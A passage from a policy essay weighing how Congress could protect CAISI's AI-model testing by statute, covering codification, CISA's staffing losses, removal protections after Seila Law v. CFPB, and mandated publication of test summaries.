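Congress could give CAISI some of an FFRDC's stability by writing it into law, which has support from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind one of the bills, told a hearing in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency. Kratsios agreed that codifying CAISI was important, MeriTalk reported, but he wanted it to focus on standards, which he called the thing NIST does well. A law that preserved CAISI without requiring it to test models could leave the US with a permanent standards office and very little testing.

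Creating an agency by law also can't guarantee that an administration will support it. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that under the Trump administration CISA has since lost a third of its workforce, and that the administration pushed out almost every senior civil servant there. When the June executive order made CISA one of three agencies responsible for setting up the classified tests of AI models, the Senate had not confirmed anyone to lead it.

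A law protecting the director from dismissal might not hold up in court. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from firing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. CAISI's director has much less power, and courts have sometimes allowed more protection for lower-ranking officials, but Congress shouldn't rely on them to do so here.

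A law about the work itself would be safer. Congress could require CAISI to test certain models, publish an unclassified summary within a fixed time and tell the relevant committees whenever an official blocked a report. Officials could still ignore the findings or delay a summary, but they couldn't quietly stop publication with an instruction to the staff. A president whose administration had just stopped the reports might veto such a bill.

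The same requirements would work for an FFRDC. Congress could write them into the law that funded the center, so the right to publish would not depend on what Commerce and the operator negotiated. CAISI could get this protection sooner because it already exists and has models to test.
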